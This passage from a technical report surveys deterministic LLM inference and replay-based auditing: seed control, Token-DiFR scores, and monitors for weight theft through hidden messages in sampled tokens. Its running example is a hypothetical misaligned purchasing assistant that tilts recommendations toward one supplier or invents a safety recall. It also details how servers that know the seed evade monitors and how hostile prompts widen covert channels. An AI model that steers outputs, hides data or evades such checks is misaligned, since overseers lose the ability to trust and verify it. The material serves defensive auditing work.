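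*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that this changing load is the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. According to its analysis, a model normally produces the same result if the entire batch is the same. But Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, repeatedly ran one prompt on its own and got different answers until they turned off a default routine for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens.

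Tiny rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. In Qi and colleagues' test, one logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of the top two tokens and changed the rest of the answer. That is the smallest change possible in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, because neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which the model was set to pick the most probable token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125. In another, both had about 46.6%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The first run therefore chose "know" and the second chose "have", and each continued from its own choice.

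Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the random draw but not the numerical noise. The noise can also change the result of a seeded draw if the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens. If rounding gave Alder's logit a lead of 0.125 over Birch's, Alder's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.53, and about 3% of seeds would produce a different supplier.

### How much the answers change

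Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Numerical noise changes wording much more often than conclusions. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. One model's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. For the other model, the figures were 484 and 16. Qi and colleagues found that the composition of the batch changed a model's call to a software function in 2 of 188 cases.

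Small errors have more chances to change the output when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation in accuracy across these setups was 9 percentage points on a mathematics contest, or about three of its 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point, even though the text of more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere.

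A dishonest server operator can blame a deliberate change on rounding errors, and an auditor who reruns the prompt under a different load can't be sure that the operator is lying. This excuse is weaker for a large pattern of changed decisions than for a few changed words. It doesn't help a misaligned model, which steers through its probabilities, because there is no reason for rounding errors to keep favouring the same supplier.

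### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. The lab had to do this for three operations, and attention was the hardest. A standard attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored entries into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and divide them differently when it is busy. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last group.

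With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, another open-source inference engine, adopted the kernels later that month. SGLang also added a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the three attention routines it tested. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

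More than a year later, the feature is still optional in both major engines. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists it as off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta and warns that it may reduce performance, without giving a figure. An earlier version of the vLLM page listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series GPUs as supported, but the current one adds older NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware.

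Recent measurements suggest that the slowdown can be much greater than 34% for larger models. Xin and colleagues compared each engine's deterministic mode with its standard mode and with Detent, their own alternative.

| Deterministic system | Response time, 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | Time per token, 30- and 70-billion-parameter models on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.39 to 1.49 times standard | 1.59 to 6.34 times standard |
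| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | not measured | 2.83 to 10.3 times standard |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.05 times standard | 1.01 to 1.22 times standard |

The single-GPU result for SGLang is close to LMSYS's figure, so the larger slowdowns probably reflect bigger models, several GPUs and heavier traffic. The largest slowdowns come from servers whose queues kept growing because they received requests faster than they could answer them. In two cases where Xin and colleagues kept the load within each system's capacity, the standard deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent.

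Detent is faster because it lets operations use fast kernels instead of forcing them all to use one slow, general-purpose kernel. Many fast kernels already give repeatable results once selected, but the engine selects a different one when the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that control this selection. An operator has to tune it to the expected traffic, and one model ran up to 4.17 times slower with settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic than with the right settings.

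Other designs control the shape of the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers. They found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74% on large models and padding recovered much of the loss. Qi and colleagues keep only the protected request's position and dimensions constant. In their main tests, one version of this method added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

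Making only some requests reproducible could reduce the overhead of audits, but the server would be able to identify those requests and could return honest outputs only for them. The overhead can also still be large. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed batch-invariant kernels cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

Even a mode advertised as deterministic needs testing with realistic traffic. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature zero or a top-p filter. The answers stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. Under Detent, which allowed only ordinary temperature sampling in this test, all 512 seeded answers from each of three models were bit-for-bit reproducible.

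### The argument from cryptography

Cryptographers have their own reason to remove randomness from software they can't fully trust. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly replaces the encryption program on many people's computers. The replacement produces messages that decrypt normally, but it is designed to leak each user's secret key to the attacker.

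Most encryption programs choose a random value for each message. The rules may require this value to be truly random, but nobody can tell from the program's output whether it is. Bellare and colleagues proved that a replacement program can use this freedom to leak the key, and that even users who know their own keys have almost no chance of noticing from the messages. They called the general problem "the danger of choice". Their proof covers a broad class of schemes that use randomness and keep no record of earlier messages.

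Bellare and colleagues' solution was encryption with unique ciphertexts, in which the recipient's software accepts at most one encrypted version of a given message at a given point in the conversation. A replacement program can either produce that version, which gives the attacker no more than the honest program would, or produce something else, which will fail to decrypt. They proved that as long as every message decrypts correctly, the attacker can't tell whether the replacement is running.

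A fixed seed restricts a server running a language model only if somebody checks the response and rejects any that differs from the one the seed prescribes. The same is true of encryption software. Even if the honest program always produces the same encrypted message from a given input, a dishonest program can choose among other versions if the recipient's software would accept them.

With that check in place, the argument applies fairly well to a tampered server. If the model, prompt, settings and seed are fixed and the arithmetic is repeatable, only one response is valid. Numerical noise weakens the argument, because an auditor who has to tolerate small differences accepts more than one response. The cryptographic guarantee is just as fragile, because no encryption scheme can provide it against a replacement program that is allowed to cause even very rare decryption failures.

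People also check every encrypted message automatically, because they have to decrypt it to read it. They can read a chatbot's answer without replaying it, so checking it takes extra computing power and someone has to decide to do it.

The analogy with encryption fails for a misaligned model. The user of an encryption program knows what the recipient should see, because the program doesn't write the message. A language model generates the text itself, so its user has no such reference, and replay can't correct a bias in the model's probabilities.

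Bellare and colleagues also left out leaks through message timing or the system around the encryption. Similarly, reproducing a response checks which tokens the server sent, but not when it sent them or how other software assembled the prompt.

### Who should control the seed

Replay can confirm that a response follows from its seed, but not that the seed was chosen fairly. If the server chooses the seed, it can favour seeds that lead to Alder, and every response will still pass the replay check. A freely chosen seed can also carry information, as Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *Steganography Without Modification*. The seed should therefore come from someone other than the party being checked.

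Letting the user choose is not always safe either. A buyer who secretly prefers Alder could keep trying seeds until the assistant agreed, then present the answer as impartial advice. One arrangement that avoids both problems uses an independent auditor:

1. Before any requests arrive, the auditor picks a long secret number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change to it.
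2. When a request arrives, the provider records the full prompt and settings and gives the request a number.
3. The auditor's system computes a seed from the secret number and the request number, then sends it to the server.
4. At the end of the audit period, the auditor reveals the secret number, and anyone with the request numbers can check the seeds.

The published hash commits the auditor to the seeds, so the auditor can't change them later to protect the provider or accuse it unfairly. The provider has to commit too, by recording the prompt before it learns the seed. Otherwise, the server could keep making small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the suppliers, until the seed produced a particular answer. The record also has to include abandoned runs, because a server that could discard an answer and request a new seed could select the output in the same way.

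The server has to know the seed before it can generate the answer, but this does no harm if the prompt is already fixed and the server couldn't have predicted the seed any earlier. The auditor should keep the secret number from the provider and its users until the audit period ends, because they could use it to work out all the remaining seeds.

A well-known constant is a poor choice of seed because anyone with the same model and setup could work out an answer in advance and adjust the prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode uses 42 unless the request specifies another seed, which is convenient for debugging but carries this risk. A constant seed would also mislead an investigator who counts recommendations. Every buyer who sent the same question would get the same answer, so an honest assistant with 50/50 odds could name Alder every time. A separate seed for each request avoids this. The random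 numbers also have to stay with the request if the server moves it to a different place in the batch, which Zhao and colleagues had to build into their system.

These rules are mainly a defence against a dishonest server or provider. An ordinary misaligned model doesn't see its seed and can tilt its probabilities without knowing it. But keeping seeds secret still matters if the model works as an agent with access to other computers. A model that could read its seeds would know in advance which unlikely outputs the sampler would pick, so a logged probability of 1 in 1,000 would no longer mean the act was unlikely.

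### Hardware, logs and privacy

A recorded seed is useful only while someone can reproduce the system that used it. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only with the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model across GPUs. Detent has similar limits. An outside auditor would need to own or rent matching equipment, and a provider that upgraded its GPUs would have to keep some old ones to replay old answers. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip would need a matching setup for each.

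Researchers are loosening some of these restrictions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses changes in the number of GPUs that share the model, which ordinary batch-invariant kernels do not cover. Higher precision also helps, though using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles memory use and running time. When Yuan and colleagues switched from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers, the share of one model's answers that diverged across their 12 setups fell from over 90% to 2.2%. Their compromise, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and kept divergence below 3.4%. Neither option guarantees an exact match, but both make it harder for a dishonest server to blame discrepancies on rounding.

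The seed takes up only a few bytes, but replay also requires the complete prompt. A purchasing assistant's prompt might include confidential bids and earlier messages, and an agent's could include every file and web page it read. Keeping all this for an auditor creates a new store of sensitive data and may conflict with privacy rules like those that limited Anthropic's engineers during the 2025 faults.

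A provider could reduce the risk by letting the auditor choose a random sample after the answers have gone out, then deleting the other prompts. If a server had changed one answer in ten, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one changed answer. Sampling can detect a consistent bias across many small orders, but it can't be relied on to catch a single dishonest decision about a very large contract. A firm might reasonably keep full records of its largest contracts and sample the rest.

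### The case against deterministic evaluation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making inference deterministic by default would do harm. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and one fixed answer hides that distribution. They claim that judging a model by a single run at temperature zero rewards memorised benchmark answers, hides abilities that appear only when the model can try several approaches, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and misses rare but dangerous behaviour.

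To test the first claim, they gave 17 models four standard language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They then reworded the questions without changing the correct answers, and divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. A ratio near 1 means rewording barely reduced accuracy. Claude's ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with one answer at temperature zero, and 0.85 to 0.91 with random sampling. Most of the other models also had higher ratios with random sampling.

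However, the two conditions differed in more than randomness. In the sampling condition, each model answered ten times and the majority answer counted, while the temperature-zero condition used a single answer. Majority voting often helps by itself because occasional mistakes get outvoted. The result is good evidence for asking more than once, but it doesn't show that reproducible answers are worse. If Joshi and colleagues had recorded a different seed for each of the ten answers, the experiment would have been repeatable and the score would have been the same.

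Reproducibility does not require a single seed. SGLang's documentation recommends a different seed for each request when users want varied answers that they can still reproduce. Yuan and colleagues, who documented numerical noise, also advise researchers to run several random samples and report the average with error bars if they have the resources.

Joshi and colleagues are right that a single run at temperature zero would almost certainly miss an assistant that invents a safety recall in one answer out of 1,000, and that repeating the run with the same seed would not help. They also point out that a prompt that makes a deterministic system misbehave once will do so every time. Unpredictable seeds would make such a prompt less reliable, unless the model nearly always misbehaves on it.

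They object to determinism as a general rule but accept it for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. For most other purposes, they prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, meaning that the rates of different answers stay the same even if individual answers vary. An auditor looking for steering needs both kinds of reproducibility. Stable rates over many seeds can reveal a tilt towards Alder, while exact repeatability lets the auditor reproduce a single invented recall.

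## Checking outputs by replaying them with the same seed

An auditor with the prompt and the seed can check an answer even if the arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. The mismatches this causes are rare and usually small, so the auditor can allow for them and still catch a server that replaces the sampler's choices with its own. Two overlapping teams, Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al., developed this form of replay in late 2025 to detect tampered or faulty servers, not misaligned models.

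### The procedure

1. The provider logs the prompt, the served text, the seed and the sampler settings, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. A trusted machine feeds the prompt and the served text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position at once.
3. The machine uses the seed and each token's position to rebuild the random numbers that an honest sampler would have used there.
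4. It combines these numbers with the logits to find the prescribed token, then compares that token with the served one.

The machine processes the served text instead of generating its own because a single mismatch, even without tampering, can make two runs diverge. *LLM-42* found that two runs almost always agree on the next token when their preceding text is the same, and that most of the divergence comes after the first disagreement.

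Suppose an answer begins "I recommend Alder because", but the seed should have produced "Birch". If the checking machine generated its own answer, the text after "Birch" would be about that supplier, and many of the later words would differ from the served answer. If it instead predicts each word from the served text before it, it finds one mismatch, at the supplier's name, and then checks whether the rest is what the model would have produced after "Alder".

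### Scoring a mismatch

A simple count of mismatches treats a rounding error and a deliberate change alike. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far each served token was from winning the draw. Their score, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), applies to engines that use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds seeded noise to every logit and picks the highest total:

δ = [z(a) + T × g(a)] − [z(b) + T × g(b)]

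Here a is the prescribed token, b is the served token, z is a logit on the trusted machine, T is the temperature and g is the noise rebuilt from the seed. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same, and infinite if the trusted machine's top-k or top-p filter would have removed the served token. Karvonen and colleagues cap the score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

In the weather example at temperature 1, the seed used earlier selects "grey" by a wide margin. The table compares that seed with an invented one that produces a near-tie.

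| Served word | Noisy total, wide gap | Score | Noisy total, near-tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2.09 | 0.63 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| grey | 2.72 | 0 | 2.72 | 0 |
| sugary | −0.51 | 3.23 | −0.51 | 3.23 |

In the near-tie, numerical noise that lowered the logit of "grey" by only 0.02 would make an honest server return "overcast", so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering. In the other case, noise would have to shift the difference between the two logits by 0.63, which would be unusual. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B correctly, 99.9% of the tokens that passed the trusted machine's filters scored about 0.1 or less. But a few scored above 1.9, and the filters rejected about 0.04% of honest tokens, so one large score doesn't prove tampering.

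In engines that use the inverse probability transform, each token occupies a piece of the line from 0 to 1, and the auditor measures how far the seeded number lies from the served token's piece. If the seed yields 0.60, the prescribed token is "grey", whose piece runs from 0.512 to 0.931. An honest server could return "overcast" only if numerical noise had moved the boundary between the two tokens by 0.088. If the seed yielded 0.513, a shift of about 0.001 would be enough. Both teams score a served token by centring a narrow bell curve on the seeded number and measuring how much of the curve falls within the token's piece.

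### What the score detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. To see how much honest servers differ, they ran each model correctly on two types of GPU, on one GPU or four, and with two inference engines. They then introduced one fault at a time.

Honest servers reportedly matched the trusted machine on over 98% of tokens, but the detailed results vary by model and setup. The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest setup. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on nearly 100% with identical hardware, 97% on an older type of GPU and 95% with a different inference engine.

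The main detector averages the scores over a batch of tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, with honest results pooled from several GPU setups. Accuracy is measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a batch from the faulty server scores higher than one from an honest server. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

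| Fault | Tokens that still match | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 85% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model stored in 4 bits | 93% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 96% | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.556 | 0.769 |

The score detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. An auditor who wants few false alarms needs somewhat more text. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC for this fault was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

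On this mixed hardware, the average score did not reliably detect the temperature change. Raising the temperature to 1.1 makes the Gumbel noise only 10% larger, so it usually changes a token only if two totals were already close, and the resulting scores are small. The average also failed to detect a sampler that ignored the model's probabilities at 1% of positions and chose with equal probability between the two most likely tokens. This sampler produced a few large scores, but ordinary differences between GPUs produced large scores too.

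Cross-entropy detected both faults, and so did the average score when the two machines had identical setups. Karvonen and colleagues also detected the sampling fault on mixed hardware by using only the most extreme scores, which gave an AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

The sampling fault is the closest of these to steering, because the server replaces one plausible token with another. A server that favoured Alder might change far fewer tokens. If it changed the supplier in one answer in ten, and answers averaged 200 tokens, it would change one token in 2,000. Honest servers usually produce mismatches much more often than that. An auditor who suspects this kind of steering should therefore check the token that names the supplier, where one answer in ten would have a mismatch, usually with a wide gap.

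Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, a more sensitive check of the model itself. At a given token, the server uses a shared random matrix to compress several thousand numbers that the model computes internally to a handful, which it sends as a fingerprint. The trusted machine computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. The check needs no sampling seed, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999.

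However, Activation-DiFR can't detect dishonest sampling. A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the text was sampled correctly from the seed. An answer that names Alder would have a valid fingerprint even if the seed should have produced Birch.

Outsiders can already use Token-DiFR to check open models at temperature zero, where there is no seed to share. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could still pass this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

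### Why varied text gives little cover

Once the auditor has the seed, a server can pass off a changed token, such as one naming a different supplier, as numerical noise only if the draw was nearly a tie. Near-ties are more common when entropy is high, but they are still a small share of draws. For two equally likely tokens at temperature 1, the gap between their noisy totals (log-probability plus Gumbel noise from the seed) is more than 1.1 for half of all seeds and less than 0.1 for only 5%. If one token has a probability of 99%, the gap is less than 0.1 for about 0.2% of seeds.

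*MarginGate* (2026) found that numerical noise rarely changed tokens at temperature zero, and that the changes occurred where the top logits were nearly tied. Rechecking only the steps with near-ties was enough to make whole answers repeatable. These were 19% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Commercial servers seem noisier than a laboratory machine but still mostly predictable. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that branched wherever answers diverged. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, compared with 99.8% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment.

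This predictability limits how far a dishonest server could shift the orders without leaving mismatches that are hard to explain. Suppose the auditor accepts gaps of up to 0.1 as numerical noise, and the assistant answers with just the supplier's name. About 5% of answers would be near-ties, and half of those would go to Birch under the seed. Changing those answers to Alder would raise Alder's share from 50% to 52.5%, which the firm could detect by counting about 5,200 recommendations. If the seed gave one large contract to Birch, there would be only a 5% chance that the draw was close enough for a change to pass as numerical noise.

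Replaying outputs similarly limits the size of hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that when the auditor has the seed, more than one token would pass the check at only about 2% of positions, and usually only two would. At one bit for each of these positions, a 500-token story could hide about 10 bits, compared with up to 550 if the auditor didn't have the seed. They caution that the estimate is very simplified and that hostile prompts might increase the number of such positions.

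### Limiting what a tampered server can send

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft of model weights as a game between an attacker and a warden, the program that decides whether to flag a response.

1. The attacker prepares a sender inside the server and a receiver outside it.
2. The sender gets a random secret, which stands in for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The sender produces a response.
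4. The warden examines the response and the seed. If it flags the response, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise, the receiver tries to reconstruct the secret, and the attacker wins if every bit is correct.

A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest responses and the attacker wins hardly more often than by guessing.

For each served token, the warden estimates the probability that an honest server with the same seed and ordinary numerical noise would have returned it. Rinberg and colleagues call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. The warden accepts any token whose likelihood is above a threshold. If it would accept three different tokens at some position, the server can send at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits at that position, and it can send nothing where only one token would be accepted. Adding up these limits gives the maximum number of bits the server can send, however it encodes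 a message in the tokens.

The likelihood estimate gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. They call a token below the threshold "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices by logit, and "dangerous" otherwise. If the cutoff is eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits (log₂ 8).

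For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. If a server's daily output equaled the size of the model's weights, stealing them would take at least 200 days instead of one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that hostile prompts could reduce this 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold.

The baseline makes the slowdown look larger than it would be against a careful attacker. The theoretical maximum of about 16 bits per token assumes that the server can send any token at all, which would usually produce gibberish. The ceiling is 0.5% of that maximum, or about 0.08 bits. Honest text from this model had about 0.4 bits of entropy per token in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, so the guaranteed improvement is closer to fivefold against an attacker who already had to keep the text statistically normal. The actual improvement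 may be larger, because the ceiling is a worst case.

The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (1 in 10,000) in the body. The lower figure is probably intended, because the plots show the rate in percent. The rate applies to each token, so at 1%, more than 99% of honest 500-token responses would contain a false alarm, compared with about 5% at 1 in 10,000.

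The ceiling also depends on the trusted machine running as intended and on a complete log of inputs and outputs that nobody can alter later. The attacker must have no other way to send data, such as through the timing of responses, and must not be able to predict which responses the auditor will check.

The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if this assumption fails, but elsewhere their paper allows outside users to choose seeds.

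### Adding up evidence across responses

A monitor that runs for months on a busy server will raise many false alarms even at a rate of one per 10,000 tokens, and a patient attacker may never leave strong evidence in any single response. The monitor in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) accumulates evidence over many responses and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

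In tests of four open models, between 0.40% and 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the prescribed ones, and 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. A mismatch alone is therefore a poor warning sign, but where it occurs is informative. Honest tokens mismatched 10% to 40% of the time where the top two noisy totals were closest, and less than 0.1% of the time where the gap was widest.

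The monitor applies seven yes-or-no tests to each response. One test is positive if the response has a mismatch at a position where the prescribed token led by at least about 0.5. The provider first measures how often each test is positive on responses from a server it knows to be clean, then adds a safety margin to that rate. Each test has a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every response, like the score Su and colleagues used to detect watermarks.

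Suppose 10% of honest responses are positive, but about half of the recent responses have been. The monitor multiplies the score by 5 (50% divided by 10%) if the next response is positive and by 0.56 (50% divided by 90%) if it is negative. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half of the responses continue to be positive, the score passes 200 after about a dozen responses.

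The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts. The chance that the provider underestimated the honest rates is also at most 0.5%, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on servers that hid data in their choice of tokens, some with knowledge of the seed and some without. For each setting, they resampled 250 responses to create 1,000 streams of 250. The table's last column covers three amounts of hidden data, from smallest to largest.

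| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with a mismatch | Median responses before alarm, seed unknown | Streams flagged within 250 responses, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |

The monitor flagged every stream from servers without the seed, and it never flagged an honest stream. When the server had the seed, detection ranged from complete to none. The monitor did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Honest streams from these models had more mismatches at wide gaps, so tampering stood out less. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible.

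Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' classification by raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This flagged at least 98% of honest streams but none of the streams from tampered servers that didn't know the seed. The tampered tokens were all among the model's top choices, so the rule never classified them as dangerous, while honest noise occasionally caused a mismatch on a less likely token. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the results for individual tokens.

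The new monitor's 1% limit holds only if the prompts, hardware and software are the same as when the provider measured the honest rates. The test servers also handled one request at a time, so a busy commercial service might have more honest mismatches.

A monitor for the supplier problem could be simpler, because it would only need to check the token that names the supplier. If honest noise changed that token in 2% of answers and a dishonest server changed it in 10%, a running score of this kind would reach 200 after roughly 60 answers. Counting names would take about 320 answers and would also require knowing how often an honest assistant names Alder.

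### Costs and speculative decoding

Replay is faster than generation because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that processing existing tokens is typically 3 to 10 times as fast. The speedup is smaller for short answers to long prompts, because the trusted machine has to process the prompt too.

Checking only a random sample of responses helps to protect privacy and takes less compute than checking them all. Detecting subtle tampering may require a large sample, because each response adds only a little evidence. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, the auditor would need to check 12,460 responses to have a 99% chance of including at least 100 that contain it.

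The auditor also has to reproduce the server's sampling code exactly. The sampler in the Ollama engine, for example, skips the random draw if the filters leave only one token. A replay that made the draw anyway could use the wrong random numbers from then on. If the sampler adds a watermark, the trusted machine also needs the watermark's secret key.

Speculative decoding also complicates replay. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once, which often makes generation two to three times as fast. In one standard version, a token can be an accepted guess, a replacement for a rejected guess, or a bonus token added after the main model accepts every guess, and each case uses random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server log which case applied to each token so that the auditor can replay both models, but neither team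 tested this.

Newer designs meant to increase speed could also make such replays easier. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a system that computes its random draws from the request's seed and the token's position, so separate GPUs can reproduce them without exchanging random numbers. *Pando* (2026) uses Gumbel noise that the system can draw before the draft model starts. Given that noise, the main model's probabilities determine each token, so an auditor who has the noise could in principle use the ordinary check.

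*EigenAI* (2026) takes a stricter approach and makes the whole computation repeatable bit for bit. Anyone can then settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are identical, without scores or thresholds. This requires tightly controlled hardware and software.

### Checking a model without its weights

The auditor needs the model's weights to run any of these replays. A provider can check its own servers, and anyone can check a company that serves an open model. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider's own checks or on an auditor the provider has given the weights to.

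Cryptographic proofs are a possible alternative. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that no other weights would match, and then proves that an output came from the committed model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) produced a proof for one run of Llama-2-70B in 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights.

That proof covered only 5 of the 163 parts of the computation, three of which the system had chosen at random. If a single false step lay outside the other two parts, the proof would have had about a 2% chance of covering it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The system also supports only greedy decoding, so there is no random draw to check. *Sable* (2026) covers random sampling, and its verifier recomputes the seed and the random numbers itself.

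*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes an arrangement for two parties who don't trust each other's hardware. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random and asks the other party to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. Any part of the output that such a computation can't predict could be hidden data.

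### What replay cannot see

A model that leans towards Alder passes all of these checks because the trusted machine runs the same weights, and so does one that occasionally invents a safety recall. A longer record or a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the served text and the replay match. Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs wouldn't help either, because the right model did compute the answer.

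None of these experiments involved a misaligned model. The researchers tampered with the sampler, the seed, the numerical precision or the settings, so their detection rates don't measure the chance of catching a model that steers through its own probabilities.

Replay could catch a misaligned model that had broken into its server and taken over the sampler, because the served tokens would no longer follow from the seed. This would work only if the model couldn't also alter the log or the trusted machine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating that machine, if necessary with almost no network connection. The trusted copy of the weights also has to be clean. If someone had trained a preference for Alder into the model before the provider made the copy, the preference would be in both copies.

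A successful replay can still help investigators of a misaligned model. It rules out the sampler as the source of any bias and shows that the probabilities on the trusted machine match those that produced the served answers, apart from numerical noise. Investigators can then look for bias in those probabilities.

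## Auditing the model's probabilities

Once a matching replay has ruled out tampering with the sampler, an auditor with access to the weights or logits can read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many recorded answers. This is the most direct check on a misaligned model that doesn't control its server, because it can steer only through those probabilities.

### What a single reading shows

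Suppose the assistant's answer has reached "I recommend", and the model gives Alder a probability of 0.55 and Birch 0.45. Someone counting orders would need about 1,300 of them to tell this from an even split. Reading the logits takes one forward pass (a single run of the network over the text so far) and shows that Alder's logit is higher by 0.20.

Numerical noise limits how small a tilt the auditor can detect this way. A 51% tilt corresponds to a logit lead of only 0.04, which 16-bit rounding could hide. Running the audit in 32-bit precision mostly avoids this problem.

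The probability from a single question is also weak evidence of how the assistant treats buyers in general, because it changes with the wording. Suppose Alder's probability averages 0.55 over the buyers' questions, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The auditor would then need about 50 questions to detect the tilt, compared with 1,300 orders if the auditor counted orders at the same error rates. The auditor needs fewer because reading the probabilities avoids the noise from random sampling, which is much larger than the noise from wording.

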